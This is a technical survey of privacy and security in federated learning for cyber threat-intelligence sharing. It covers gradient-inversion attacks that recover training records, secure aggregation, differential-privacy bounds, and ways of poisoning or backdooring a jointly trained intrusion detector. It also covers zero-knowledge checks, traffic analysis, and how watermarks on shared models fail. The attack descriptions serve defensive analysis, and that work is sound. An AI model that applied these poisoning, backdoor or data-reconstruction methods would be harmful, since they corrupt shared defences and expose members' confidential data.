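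In *FedDef*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used gradient matching on an intrusion detector to recover a connection from KDD99, an old public data set of network attacks. They recovered the duration, protocol and service exactly. Their value for the number of bytes sent was 0.00046 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the true value was 0.0002. That is close on the detector's scale but more than twice the real number of bytes. With enough recovered records, they could also generate malicious traffic that got past Kitsune, a separate, widely studied detector.

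### What makes reconstruction harder

Members normally train on batches of records, and the gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its records. If the example also included a second malicious file with features 1 and 0, the division would give 1 and 1.67, which are not the features of either file. Chen and colleagues proved that the simple formula works only for a batch of one record.

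Larger networks give the attacker another way to recover files. Many networks use neurons that switch off for some inputs and then contribute nothing to the gradient. If only one file in the batch switches a neuron on, the division for that neuron returns that file exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses each recovered file to recover others. Suppose one neuron responds only to file A, a second to A and B, and a third to B and C. The attacker recovers A, subtracts its contribution from the second neuron's gradient to recover B, and then recovers C from the third neuron in the same way.

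A server that only watched the training recovered every record in a batch of 64 from a table of phone sensor readings, 47.5% of a batch of 128, and 11.5% of a batch of 256. The test used a small, untrained network and a single gradient step, so it is close to the worst case for the member. The server recovered unusual records first, because they activate neurons that respond to little else. The record of a tool built for one victim would therefore probably be among the first to leak.

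Most tests use images, and on these the attacks have proved weaker than they first seemed. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reconstruction got worse with larger batches, sharper images, bigger networks and better-trained models. A single image processed alone was harder to recover from a 50-layer network than a batch of 64 images from an 18-layer one.

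Guo and colleagues also conclude that several local steps per round protect members, but their results support this mainly when the server ignores those steps. When the server had the members' training settings, reconstructions scored between 0.30 and 0.53 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and going from one pass over the data to five made almost no difference. When the server ignored the local steps, reconstructions scored between 0.13 and 0.23. In a sharing community, the coordinator usually chooses the training settings.

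In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues call reconstruction of training images improbable for modern image models, even with one image per batch. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. They assume that the server follows the protocol and has no model of what the data look like, and they leave open whether the result holds for other kinds of data.

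Running more local training steps before sharing an update apparently doesn't protect text. *SOMP* (2026) attacked updates to GPT-2, an early language model, that members had trained on short film reviews. Even after 20 local passes over the data, the recovered text overlapped with the original by about 95%, measured by single words. A team that fine-tunes a language model on incident reports therefore can't count on local steps to hide them. For tables of numbers, *TabLeak* (2022) recovered records better than guessing even after many local updates.

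Malware detectors often work on data that is more like a table than a picture. A typical detector feeds a few thousand numbers per file into fully connected layers, the design that leaks training data most easily. To limit this leakage, a federated detector of this kind needs large batches at the very least, and a member with only 50 samples can't provide them.

A dishonest server can do much more, because it sends out the model and can choose parameters that isolate individual records. With altered parameters and a sample of similar data, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered complete batches of 512 sensor records. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that certifies when the attacker has isolated a single record. People had thought that tables were safer than pictures because an attacker without such a test can't tell a correct row of numbers from a wrong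 one, whereas a wrong picture looks wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that members can detect altered parameters if they inspect the model they receive.

These doubts have already stopped one project, a Swedish pilot that Valadi and colleagues describe, in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart patients would return to hospital. The data protection authority concluded that an attacker might recover patients' data from the local models, and the providers did not extend the project. The authority has since taken a more favourable position, provided that organisations assess the specific risks.

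### Adding up updates without seeing them

The server needs only the sum of the updates, so members can hide the individual ones with random masks that cancel out, as they can with counts of sightings. In secure aggregation, each pair of members agrees on a secret mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose members A, B and C have updates of 4, −1 and 6. A and B share the mask 20, A and C share −7, and B and C share 31:

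| Member | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 20 − 7 | 17 |
| B | −1 | − 20 + 31 | 10 |
| C | 6 | + 7 − 31 | −18 |

The three messages add up to 9, the same total as the real updates. For a weighted average, each member multiplies its update by its number of files before masking it. Real systems work with remainders, as in secret sharing, so that a masked number looks completely random. Two members can generate millions of masks from one short shared key, so this method takes much less computation than training under multiparty homomorphic encryption. However, everyone sees the resulting model.

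The masks cancel only if every member's masked number reaches the server. If C's connection fails, the server has only 17 and 10, which add up to 27 instead of 3. The extra 24 comes from the masks that A and B share with C. Each member therefore splits its key into secret shares before the round and distributes them to the others. If C drops out, the others can use their shares to rebuild C's masks, and the server can subtract those masks from the total.

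This repair is unsafe if C was only slow. If its −18 arrives after all, the server already knows C's masks and can work out the 6. The protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017 prevents this by having each member add an extra mask that it chooses alone. The other members then reveal either the pairwise masks of a member that dropped out or the extra mask of a member that delivered, but never both for the same member.

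Summing updates hides little when only a few members contribute. With two members, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's, and with three, any two can together work out the third's. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) notes that inference attacks become much less effective once a sum covers more than 100 updates, but a sectoral community may have only ten or twenty members. The paper also shows that a server can recover individual updates from the sums by observing many rounds. In the simplest case, if one member takes part in one round and misses the next, the difference between the two sums is roughly that member's update.

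A dishonest server can also send members different models, chosen so that only one member's update affects certain parameters. Guo and colleagues describe attacks of this kind that work despite secure aggregation. Members can guard against being sent different models by comparing hashes of the ones they received. Secure aggregation also makes a poisoned update harder to notice, because it hides individual updates.

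Even if every participant is honest and the masks work perfectly, they all receive the finished model. It leaks information about the training files, as any other model trained on them would, and the participants have white-box access to it. They also see every intermediate version, and *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) warns that seeing how the model changes over the rounds allows attacks that a single version would not.

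### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy deals with the result itself. It requires the training method to be random, and to behave almost the same whether or not a particular record is in the data. For any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results, a method $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

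A smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Delta allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, for example 1 in 100,000.

For example, suppose a community wants to publish how many of its members have encountered a certain kind of malware. One member can change this count by at most 1, so the community adds random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 1$, the published number is off by about 1 on average. This error hardly matters if the true count is 80, but it makes a count of 1 hard to distinguish from 0.

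A model is harder to protect because an unusual record can have an enormous gradient. DP-SGD, the usual training method, therefore limits every record's influence before it adds noise:

1. Pick a random batch and calculate a separate gradient for each record.
2. Shorten every gradient that is longer than a limit $C$. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
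3. Add up the gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size, take a training step, and add the step's privacy loss to a running total.

If a member does this before it sends anything, the noise also protects the records in its updates from the server.

The protection depends heavily on what counts as one record. Protecting single files hides whether the bank contributed a particular PDF, but not whether the bank took part. For a group of $k$ records, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$, so ten variants of the same malware at $\varepsilon = 1$ have a joint guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 10$. To protect a whole organisation, the community has to limit the size of each organisation's complete update and add noise to it. This also limits what the model reveals about that organisation's patches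 or software, which protecting single files does not do.

In a small community, hiding each organisation's entire contribution takes so much noise that the noise is much larger than the combined model updates. In *A Deployment-Oriented Privacy-Preserving CTI Framework*, Camalan and Celiktas trained a logistic regression with 11 features across five simulated organisations. They limited each update to a length of at most 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each of its numbers. The sum of the five updates has a length of at most 5 before noise is added, while the noise in that sum typically has a length of about 23 if the model has 12 parameters.

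Secure aggregation can reduce the noise. If nobody sees the individual updates, each organisation can add just a fifth of the variance, because only the sum needs the full amount. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) combines secure aggregation with noise divided among the participants. In the example, dividing the noise would bring it down to about 10, still twice the signal. With a thousand organisations, the signal could reach 1,000 while the noise stayed at about 10. Protecting whole participants therefore works much better with millions of phones than with a dozen banks.

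### What epsilon allows an attacker

The definition directly limits membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a record was in the training data. Let $S$ be all the models for which the attacker would answer "in". If the record really was in the data, the probability of that answer is the true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

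$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

Applying the definition to the answer "out" gives a second limit, which takes over when epsilon is large:

$$\text{TPR} \leq 1 - \frac{1 - \text{FPR} - \delta}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible delta, an attacker can find at most this share of the records:

| Epsilon | Highest possible true-positive rate |
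|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At an epsilon of 1, the attack is barely better than guessing. The intruder from the earlier example, who saw a 1% chance that the victim had shared the PDF, could raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, and the estimate could rise to 97%.

The limit holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. It holds even if the attacker has the model file, knows all the other records in the data, or planted some of them.

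Epsilon also grows with every training round. Camalan and Celiktas report an epsilon of 1.66 for a single round. By the standard formula for this kind of noise, 20 rounds at the same noise level would give about 8.3. An epsilon value is therefore hard to interpret without the number of rounds, the delta, and whether the guarantee covers a file or an organisation.

### The cost for rare attacks

Limiting what an attacker can learn from one file also limits what the detector can learn from it. Suppose the community's detector would have a 10% chance of flagging the PDF if nobody had submitted it. At an epsilon of 1, submitting it can raise that chance to at most 27%. The detector therefore has to be trained on several similar files before it can reliably recognise a new attack.

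If the protection covers whole organisations, the same limit applies to everything one organisation contributes, however many files that is. Members most need to learn about attacks that only one other member has seen, but they can't learn much about them from a jointly trained model with a small epsilon. The community would have to share those attacks another way, for instance as indicators.

Overall scores tend to hide this loss. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues on KDD99, differential privacy lowered the detector's accuracy from 99.6% to 98.5%, a drop of only 1.1 percentage points that almost quadrupled the number of errors. If a type of attack makes up 0.1% of the records, a detector could miss every instance and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

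Camalan and Celiktas measured how federated training and differential privacy affect performance on real threat intelligence, using 300 labelled entries from URLhaus, a public feed of malicious web addresses. The F1 score was 0.890 for local training, 0.862 for federated training and 0.699 for federated training with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1.66. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models detect malicious addresses, because about 83% of the addresses were malicious and a program that labelled every address malicious would have scored about 0.91. The differentially private model's reported precision of 0.616 is also impossible given its recall of 0.808 and this mix of addresses, because precision would have been about 0.80 even if the model had flagged every benign address.

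The results on artificial data were erratic too. The F1 score was 0.18 with the least noise (an epsilon of 5.3), 0.80 with more noise (2.5) and 0.52 with the most (1.7). More noise shouldn't improve a model, and each result came from a single random run, so chance probably explains most of the differences.

Poorly supported privacy settings seem to be common. Sedraoui, Benmachiche and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Integration of Differential Privacy in Cybersecurity Analytics*, reviewed uses of differential privacy in threat intelligence and complain that many solutions "poorly characterize or justify their privacy-utility balance". They advise organisations to try several values of epsilon and measure the effect on their own analyses, but do not recommend a value.

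### Whether the limit is too pessimistic

Using differential privacy with a large epsilon can still be reasonable. The limit describes the best possible attack by someone who knows all the other records and sees every training step. Real attackers usually know far less, and membership inference depends on small differences in confidence that even moderate noise can obscure. In the same KDD99 comparison, noise increased the average error of the reconstructed record from 0.00066 to 0.28, where 0 means a perfect copy.

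A measured attack can show how far apart theory and practice are. Rearranging the first limit gives the smallest epsilon that is consistent with an attack's results:

$$\varepsilon \geq \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

In the earlier made-up example, the attack found 14% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which implies an epsilon of at least 4.9, even though that model had no protection. If the best attack on a model with a formal epsilon of 8 implies a lower bound of only 1, the noise may be giving more protection than the formal epsilon guarantees.

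But the calculation gives only a lower limit, and better attacks raise it. The likelihood-ratio attack did about ten times as well as its predecessors. Reconstruction attacks have improved too. Just by watching, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered about 95% of a batch of 128 photographs. They estimate that the best earlier attack of this kind had a limit of about 65 photographs on a network of the same width. An average over ordinary files is also a poor guide to the risk for a file written for a single victim. And an attacker in a sharing community may be better informed than most, because a fellow member knows its own contributions and the intruder has an exact copy of the malware.

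Before releasing a model, a community can test whether an attacker could tell which samples it was trained on. It can create several thousand artificial samples, including some as unusual as a tool built for one victim, train on a random half of them, and run the strongest available attack to see how many of that half it identifies. If the attack identifies the unusual ones, the community should add more noise or leave such files out of the joint training.

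## Bad contributions, traffic patterns and leaks that encryption leaves open

Masks and noise hide a member's contribution from people who might misuse it, but also from anyone who might notice a problem with it. Encryption does not hide who contacted whom or when, and it stops protecting a model once an authorised recipient decrypts it.

### A malicious capture submitted as a false alarm

Preuveneers and Joosen's *Sharing Machine Learning Models as Indicators of Compromise for Cyber Threat Intelligence* describes how an attacker could abuse the exchange of misclassified examples. The community shares an autoencoder, which raises an alarm when its error in reconstructing traffic exceeds a threshold. The attacker records their own attack, uploads the capture to MISP and reports it as a false alarm. Other members then retrain the autoencoder on it as benign traffic. If the threshold is 0.5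 and retraining lowers the attack's error from 0.9 to 0.3, every organisation that installs the new version will miss the attack.

A member who can open the capture may catch this by running the capture through other detectors. Preuveneers and Joosen also propose tags with which members can warn each other, including one for poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data). But someone has to become suspicious first, and a strict access policy lets fewer people examine the capture. In federated learning, nobody else sees it. The attacker labels it benign on their own machine and sends only an update, which secure aggregation hides among the other members' updates.

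### Limiting what one update can do

The simplest precaution is a norm limit, a maximum length for each update. Suppose nine honest members each want to raise a parameter by 1 and an attacker sends −100. The average is −9.1. With a limit of 1, the attacker can send no lower than −1, and the average is 0.8. The attacker can still push in the same direction every round.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that outliers affect less. A trimmed mean sorts the members' values for each parameter, drops the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. According to *ByzSFL* (2025), it can tolerate up to half of the members being malicious. But it also drops values from honest members whose data are unusual. In the earlier example, the bank, the hospital and the water company arrived at 2, 1 and 5. A trimmed mean would keep only the bank's 2 and lose what the water company had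 learned about attacks on industrial equipment. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, also reports that targeted poisoning, in which the attacker amplifies an update while avoiding detection, still works against robust aggregation methods.

Sorting is easy for a server that sees every update, but it takes many slow comparisons if the updates are secret. *SLVR* (2025) reduces the work by sorting only one number per member, the length of its update, inside a secure multiparty computation. An update fails if its length exceeds the median times a fixed factor. If the lengths are 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 100 and the factor is 2, the limit is 2.2 and only the last update fails. The protocol also tests each member's model on other members' data and compares its accuracy with that of the previous shared model. This can expose an update that makes the detector worse in general,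 but it is less likely to expose one that hides a single new attack, because the other members have no examples of that attack.

### Backdoors in a shared intrusion detector

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested defences against backdoors in an intrusion detector that ten simulated organisations trained together. The malicious organisations, usually two of the ten, taught the detector to label a connection benign whenever a fixed amount had been added to certain features.

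The defences compare each member's model with one that the server trains on a small trusted data set. FLTrust compares the direction of the updates. RepGuard, which Tusar and Sazid designed, compares how the models represent the trusted data internally, as well as their outputs and accuracy. The table shows how often the trigger worked:

| Trigger strength | No defence | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
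| 0.5 | 40% | 23% | 10% |
| 2 or more | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |

On a second data set, the defences also failed against a strong trigger. On a third, they reduced its success from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%. The results varied a lot between runs. At a trigger strength of 1, the attack's average success rate against RepGuard was 49% in one experiment and 68% in another.

When the defence knew the exact trigger, the 49% fell to 12%. Tusar and Sazid argue that earlier defences of this kind got near-perfect results because they had this knowledge, which a real community would not have. They still see some value in the defences because an attacker has to use a larger trigger, which is easier to notice. A larger trigger may also be harder to produce, since an attacker would have to create real traffic with the right numbers, whereas the experiment changed only the numbers that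 describe a connection.

Differential privacy did not solve the problem. The trigger still worked 73% of the time at an epsilon of 0.32 for each record, which is strong protection, compared with 90% at an epsilon of 16.5. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, which does little against a member that poisons many records, and a malicious member could also not add the noise.

### Proving that a hidden update is valid

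A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It allows a server to enforce a norm limit on updates that it can't read. The member first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the update without revealing it. Suppose the limit is 5 and the update is (3, 2). The squared length is $9 + 4 = 13$, so the member has to show that $25 - 13 = 12$ is not negative. It writes 12 with five binary digits, 01100, commits to each digit, and proves that the digits represent the right number and that each digit $b$ satisfies

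$$b(b-1) = 0,$$

which is true only for 0 and 1. An update of (30, 20) would give −1,275, which five such digits can't represent.

Checking every member's proof made secure aggregation slow or fragile in earlier systems. In EIFFeL, each member's work grows with the square of the number of members. In RoFL, the server has to abandon the round when it detects a bad update, so one malicious member can repeatedly stop the training. ACORN-robust can remove bad members but needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages for 1,000 members. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to three rounds for any number of members. Each member does about 1.6 times as much computation as in ACORN-robust, but the system can compute the sum up to 8.9 times as fast because the server spends less time waiting for replies.

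The chosen settings assume that at most 5% of participants are malicious and at most 5% drop out. In a community of 20, that allows one malicious member and one dropout. The server also has to follow the protocol.

A member could try to gain influence by submitting several valid updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes that members sign their commitments. A special kind of group signature can show that two submissions came from the same member without identifying that member.

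Malicious participants can still misreport their data within the permitted range, as Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues point out. The capture from the first example may produce an update of ordinary length. Proofs can also cover whether a member carried out a training step correctly, but according to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), practical systems keep to simple statements to limit the computation. Even a proof of correct training would not show that the label "benign" was true.

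### What SeCTIS checks

SeCTIS, the system by Arikkat and colleagues, lets members examine one another's models. It uses swarm learning, a form of federated learning in which members take turns doing the averaging. A blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can quietly change, coordinates the work. Each round has four steps:

1. Every organisation trains the model on its own data, uploads the result to a distributed file network and records its address on the blockchain.
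2. Randomly chosen members, called validators, download all the models and run them on their own test data.
3. Each validator publishes the outputs, with zero-knowledge proofs that it used the same test data for every model and reported the real outputs.
4. A randomly chosen member scores the models and averages the best 70%.

The score measures how close a model's outputs are to the average of all the models' outputs, and also takes past rounds into account.

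Arikkat and colleagues tested this with ten organisations, up to three of which mislabelled as many as half of their samples from one class. On Android malware, the wrong labels raised the share of malicious apps that the detector classified as benign from 1.74% to 5.63%, and scoring reduced it to 1.78%. On network traffic data, the share of VPN connections that the model classified as ordinary rose from 8.86% to 13.05%, and scoring reduced it to 9.12%. The bad members still scored low when three dishonest validators worked with them.

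These results support the claim that SeCTIS can filter out crude mislabelling, but not the much broader claim that it provides "complete assurance" of confidentiality and quality. The experiments always dropped three of the ten models and never included more than three bad members. With four bad members, at least one bad model would get through, and with none, three honest members would lose their contribution. All ten organisations also had the same mix of data. In a real community, a score based on closeness to the average would penalise the water company for the same reason a trimmed mean would.

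Arikkat and colleagues leave backdoors out of their attack model. A model with a backdoor could score well, since it behaves normally on test data without the trigger. The proofs cover only the validators' calculations, so they don't show whether an organisation trained honestly. Outsiders, as well as validators, may be able to try to reconstruct training data from the models. Arikkat and colleagues envisage using a public blockchain such as Ethereum, where anyone could read the models' addresses and might be able to download the models unless the members encrypt them.

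The proofs also take far longer than the training. One proof for a small network took 83 seconds, and a validator needs one for each model. Ten proofs in a row would take 14 minutes per round, compared with about 100 seconds for an organisation's ordinary work. Over the 50 rounds of training, the proofs would take more than 11 hours. A somewhat larger network, still tiny by current standards, took 199 seconds per proof. The tests all ran on single computers with a local test blockchain.

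### What traffic reveals

An observer who can't read a message can still see who sent it, when, and how long it is. If a bank normally looks up 20 indicators a day and sends 400 queries on a Saturday night, it is probably investigating an incident. A member that suddenly stops sharing may also be dealing with an incident that is keeping its analysts busy or has led its lawyers to tell them to stop. Secure aggregation doesn't hide this silence, since the server has to identify the members who dropped out to remove their masks.

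Downloads can be just as revealing. To save storage, a member can put only a model's web address and hash into MISP and keep the file on a web server. Preuveneers and Joosen warn that whoever runs this server can see the IP address, and possibly the organisation, of every analyst who downloads the model. An intruder with a stolen account could publish a detector for their own malware this way and see who downloads it. If the file is stored in MISP instead, the members' servers copy it routinely, whether or not anyone needs it.

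Batching, cover traffic and relays make such patterns harder to read. With batching, a member collects its queries and sends them together at fixed times, which hides when each query arose but delays the answers. Cover traffic fills quiet periods with dummy queries, so that an incident doesn't cause a visible peak. A relay forwards queries from many members, so the provider sees the relay's address instead of theirs. If members encrypt their queries for the provider, the relay can identify the sender but only the provider can read the query, so the two would have to cooperate to link a query to its sender. A relay protects members only if several use it at about the same time.

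### Private lookups of constant size

Camalan and Celiktas combine private lookups, federated learning and protection against traffic analysis in one prototype. The lookup uses two servers with identical copies of the indicator database. Suppose the database consists of four bits, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and a member wants the third:

1. The member picks a random set of positions, say 1 and 4, and sends it to the first server.
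2. It adds position 3 to the set and sends 1, 3 and 4 to the second server. If position 3 had already been in the set, it would have removed it.
3. Each server adds up the bits at its positions and answers "even" or "odd". The first sum is 2, which is even, and the second is 3, which is odd.
4. The answers differ, so the third bit is 1.

Each server sees only a random set of positions. If the two servers compare their sets, they immediately find the position that differs.

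To hide the size and timing of queries, Camalan and Celiktas put four lookups into every batch and send batches of constant size at fixed intervals. With two million entries, a batch took about 40 seconds and transferred about 16 megabytes, whereas an unprotected query transferred 200 to 800 bytes. Over 50 queries, the size never changed and the timing varied by less than 1%. They trained a simple model to tell from size and timing which of two indicators a member had looked up, and it did no better than guessing. This result was almost guaranteed because every message had the same size. The test also ran on a single workstation, without the irregular delays of a real network.

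Constant batches hide which indicator a member looks up, but they reveal an incident if the member sends them only when it has one. Sending a batch every five minutes, whether or not there is an incident, would prevent this but use about 4.8 gigabytes a day per member. Downloading the whole database may be easier. If an entry takes 100 bytes, two million entries take 200 megabytes, about as much as 12 batches, and the member can search the copy without anyone noticing. Private lookups are therefore most useful when a provider won't hand over its list or the list changes too quickly to copy. Because they take 40 seconds, they suit an analyst's investigation but not automatic blocking.

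The learning half of the prototype is less convincing. Camalan and Celiktas tested it separately from the lookups, only simulated secure aggregation, and left poisoning for future work. On artificial data, the federated model flagged every record as malicious, as shown by its recall of 1 and its precision equal to its accuracy. The apparent rise in F1 score from 0.665 to 0.839 with federated training is therefore not evidence of better detection. Two sets of averages over five runs also contradict each other, giving F1 scores of 0.795 and 0.289 for one round of training with the same amount of noise. The prototype shows that the parts can fit into one workflow, but these results don't show how well a community's detector would work.

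### Marking each recipient's copy

An authorised recipient can leak a decrypted model, and if every recipient has an identical copy, the owner can't tell who leaked it. Putting a different watermark, or hidden mark, in each recipient's copy makes leaks traceable. Researchers often call these individual marks fingerprints, but they also use the word for natural features of a model that help identify a copy.

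Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, distinguishes two main ways to watermark a model. The owner can write a string of bits into the parameters, but then needs the suspect model's file to check for it. The owner can also train the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs, and can then check a suspect model using only queries.

Suppose the owner creates 40 artificial files and tosses a coin for each recipient and file to decide whether that recipient's copy of the model should label the file malicious or benign. An unrelated model will match any one recipient's labels on about 20 files. If the owner accuses a recipient when at least 35 labels match, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 1.4 million for one recipient and 1 in 5,000 across 300 recipients. Requiring all 40 to match would make false accusations even rarer, but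 a thief could then escape detection by changing a single label.

This second kind of mark is technically a backdoor. In a malware detector, the owner should use harmless files for it. If the owner instead made the model label a real malicious file as benign, anyone who found that file would learn how to evade detection.

Individual copies also don't fit well with attribute-based encryption, because the owner has to know each recipient and encrypt a different file for each. The copies would take little storage, about 54 megabytes for 300 copies of the autoencoder from the MISP experiment. An advantage of separate copies is that each has its own AES key, so a leaked key would point to one account. But neither a key nor a mark can show whether the account's owner leaked the model or someone had stolen their password.

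### How marks fail

A recipient can weaken a mark without knowing where it is. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists four changes that a mark should survive: further training, storing the parameters less precisely, removing some of them, and merging the model with another. Researchers have mostly tested further training. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, one method for language models withstood extensive fine-tuning, but determined attackers may still remove or overwrite a watermark. Honest members of a sharing community may also weaken the marks, since the MISP design encourages them to adjust models to their own data.

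Model extraction can remove a mark as a side effect, because the thief's queries will probably not include the owner's secret inputs. Boenisch therefore warns that a mark may be weaker in a surrogate even if the thief doesn't try to remove it.

Several recipients can also combine their copies, for instance by averaging the parameters. Special codes can help the owner trace these recipients. Suppose four recipients have the marks 1100, 1010, 0110 and 1001. If the first two compare their copies, they can find and change the middle two digits, where they differ. They can't detect the first and last digits, which match, so the combined copy still starts with 1 and ends with 0, as only their two marks do. Larger communities and larger groups of colluders need much longer codes, and *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that existing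 marks may not hold enough bits. It also reports that combining copies can weaken the marks while the model continues to produce good images. Its method instead makes the combined model unusable, but it was designed for image generators, which work very differently from malware detectors.

Dataset inference tries to prove copying without a mark. The owner compares the suspect model's confidence on the owner's private training files with its confidence on similar files that the owner never used. This is membership inference applied to a whole collection, so small differences add up. Suppose the average confidence differs by 0.02 and the standard deviation across individual files is 0.2. A single file would reveal almost nothing, but with 10,000 files of each kind, chance would account for a difference of only about 0.003, so 0.02 would be strong evidence. However, members of a sharing community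 often have the same malware. A member who independently trained a model on some of the same files could appear to have copied the owner's model, so the owner should test only files that nobody else had.

All of these methods require access to the suspect model, or at least to its outputs. A competitor who sells a stolen detector has to let customers use it, so the owner can buy access and check. But an intruder who wants to evade the detector can test malware against it on their own computer, without showing the model to anyone. The owner has nothing to check and may not know that the model has leaked.
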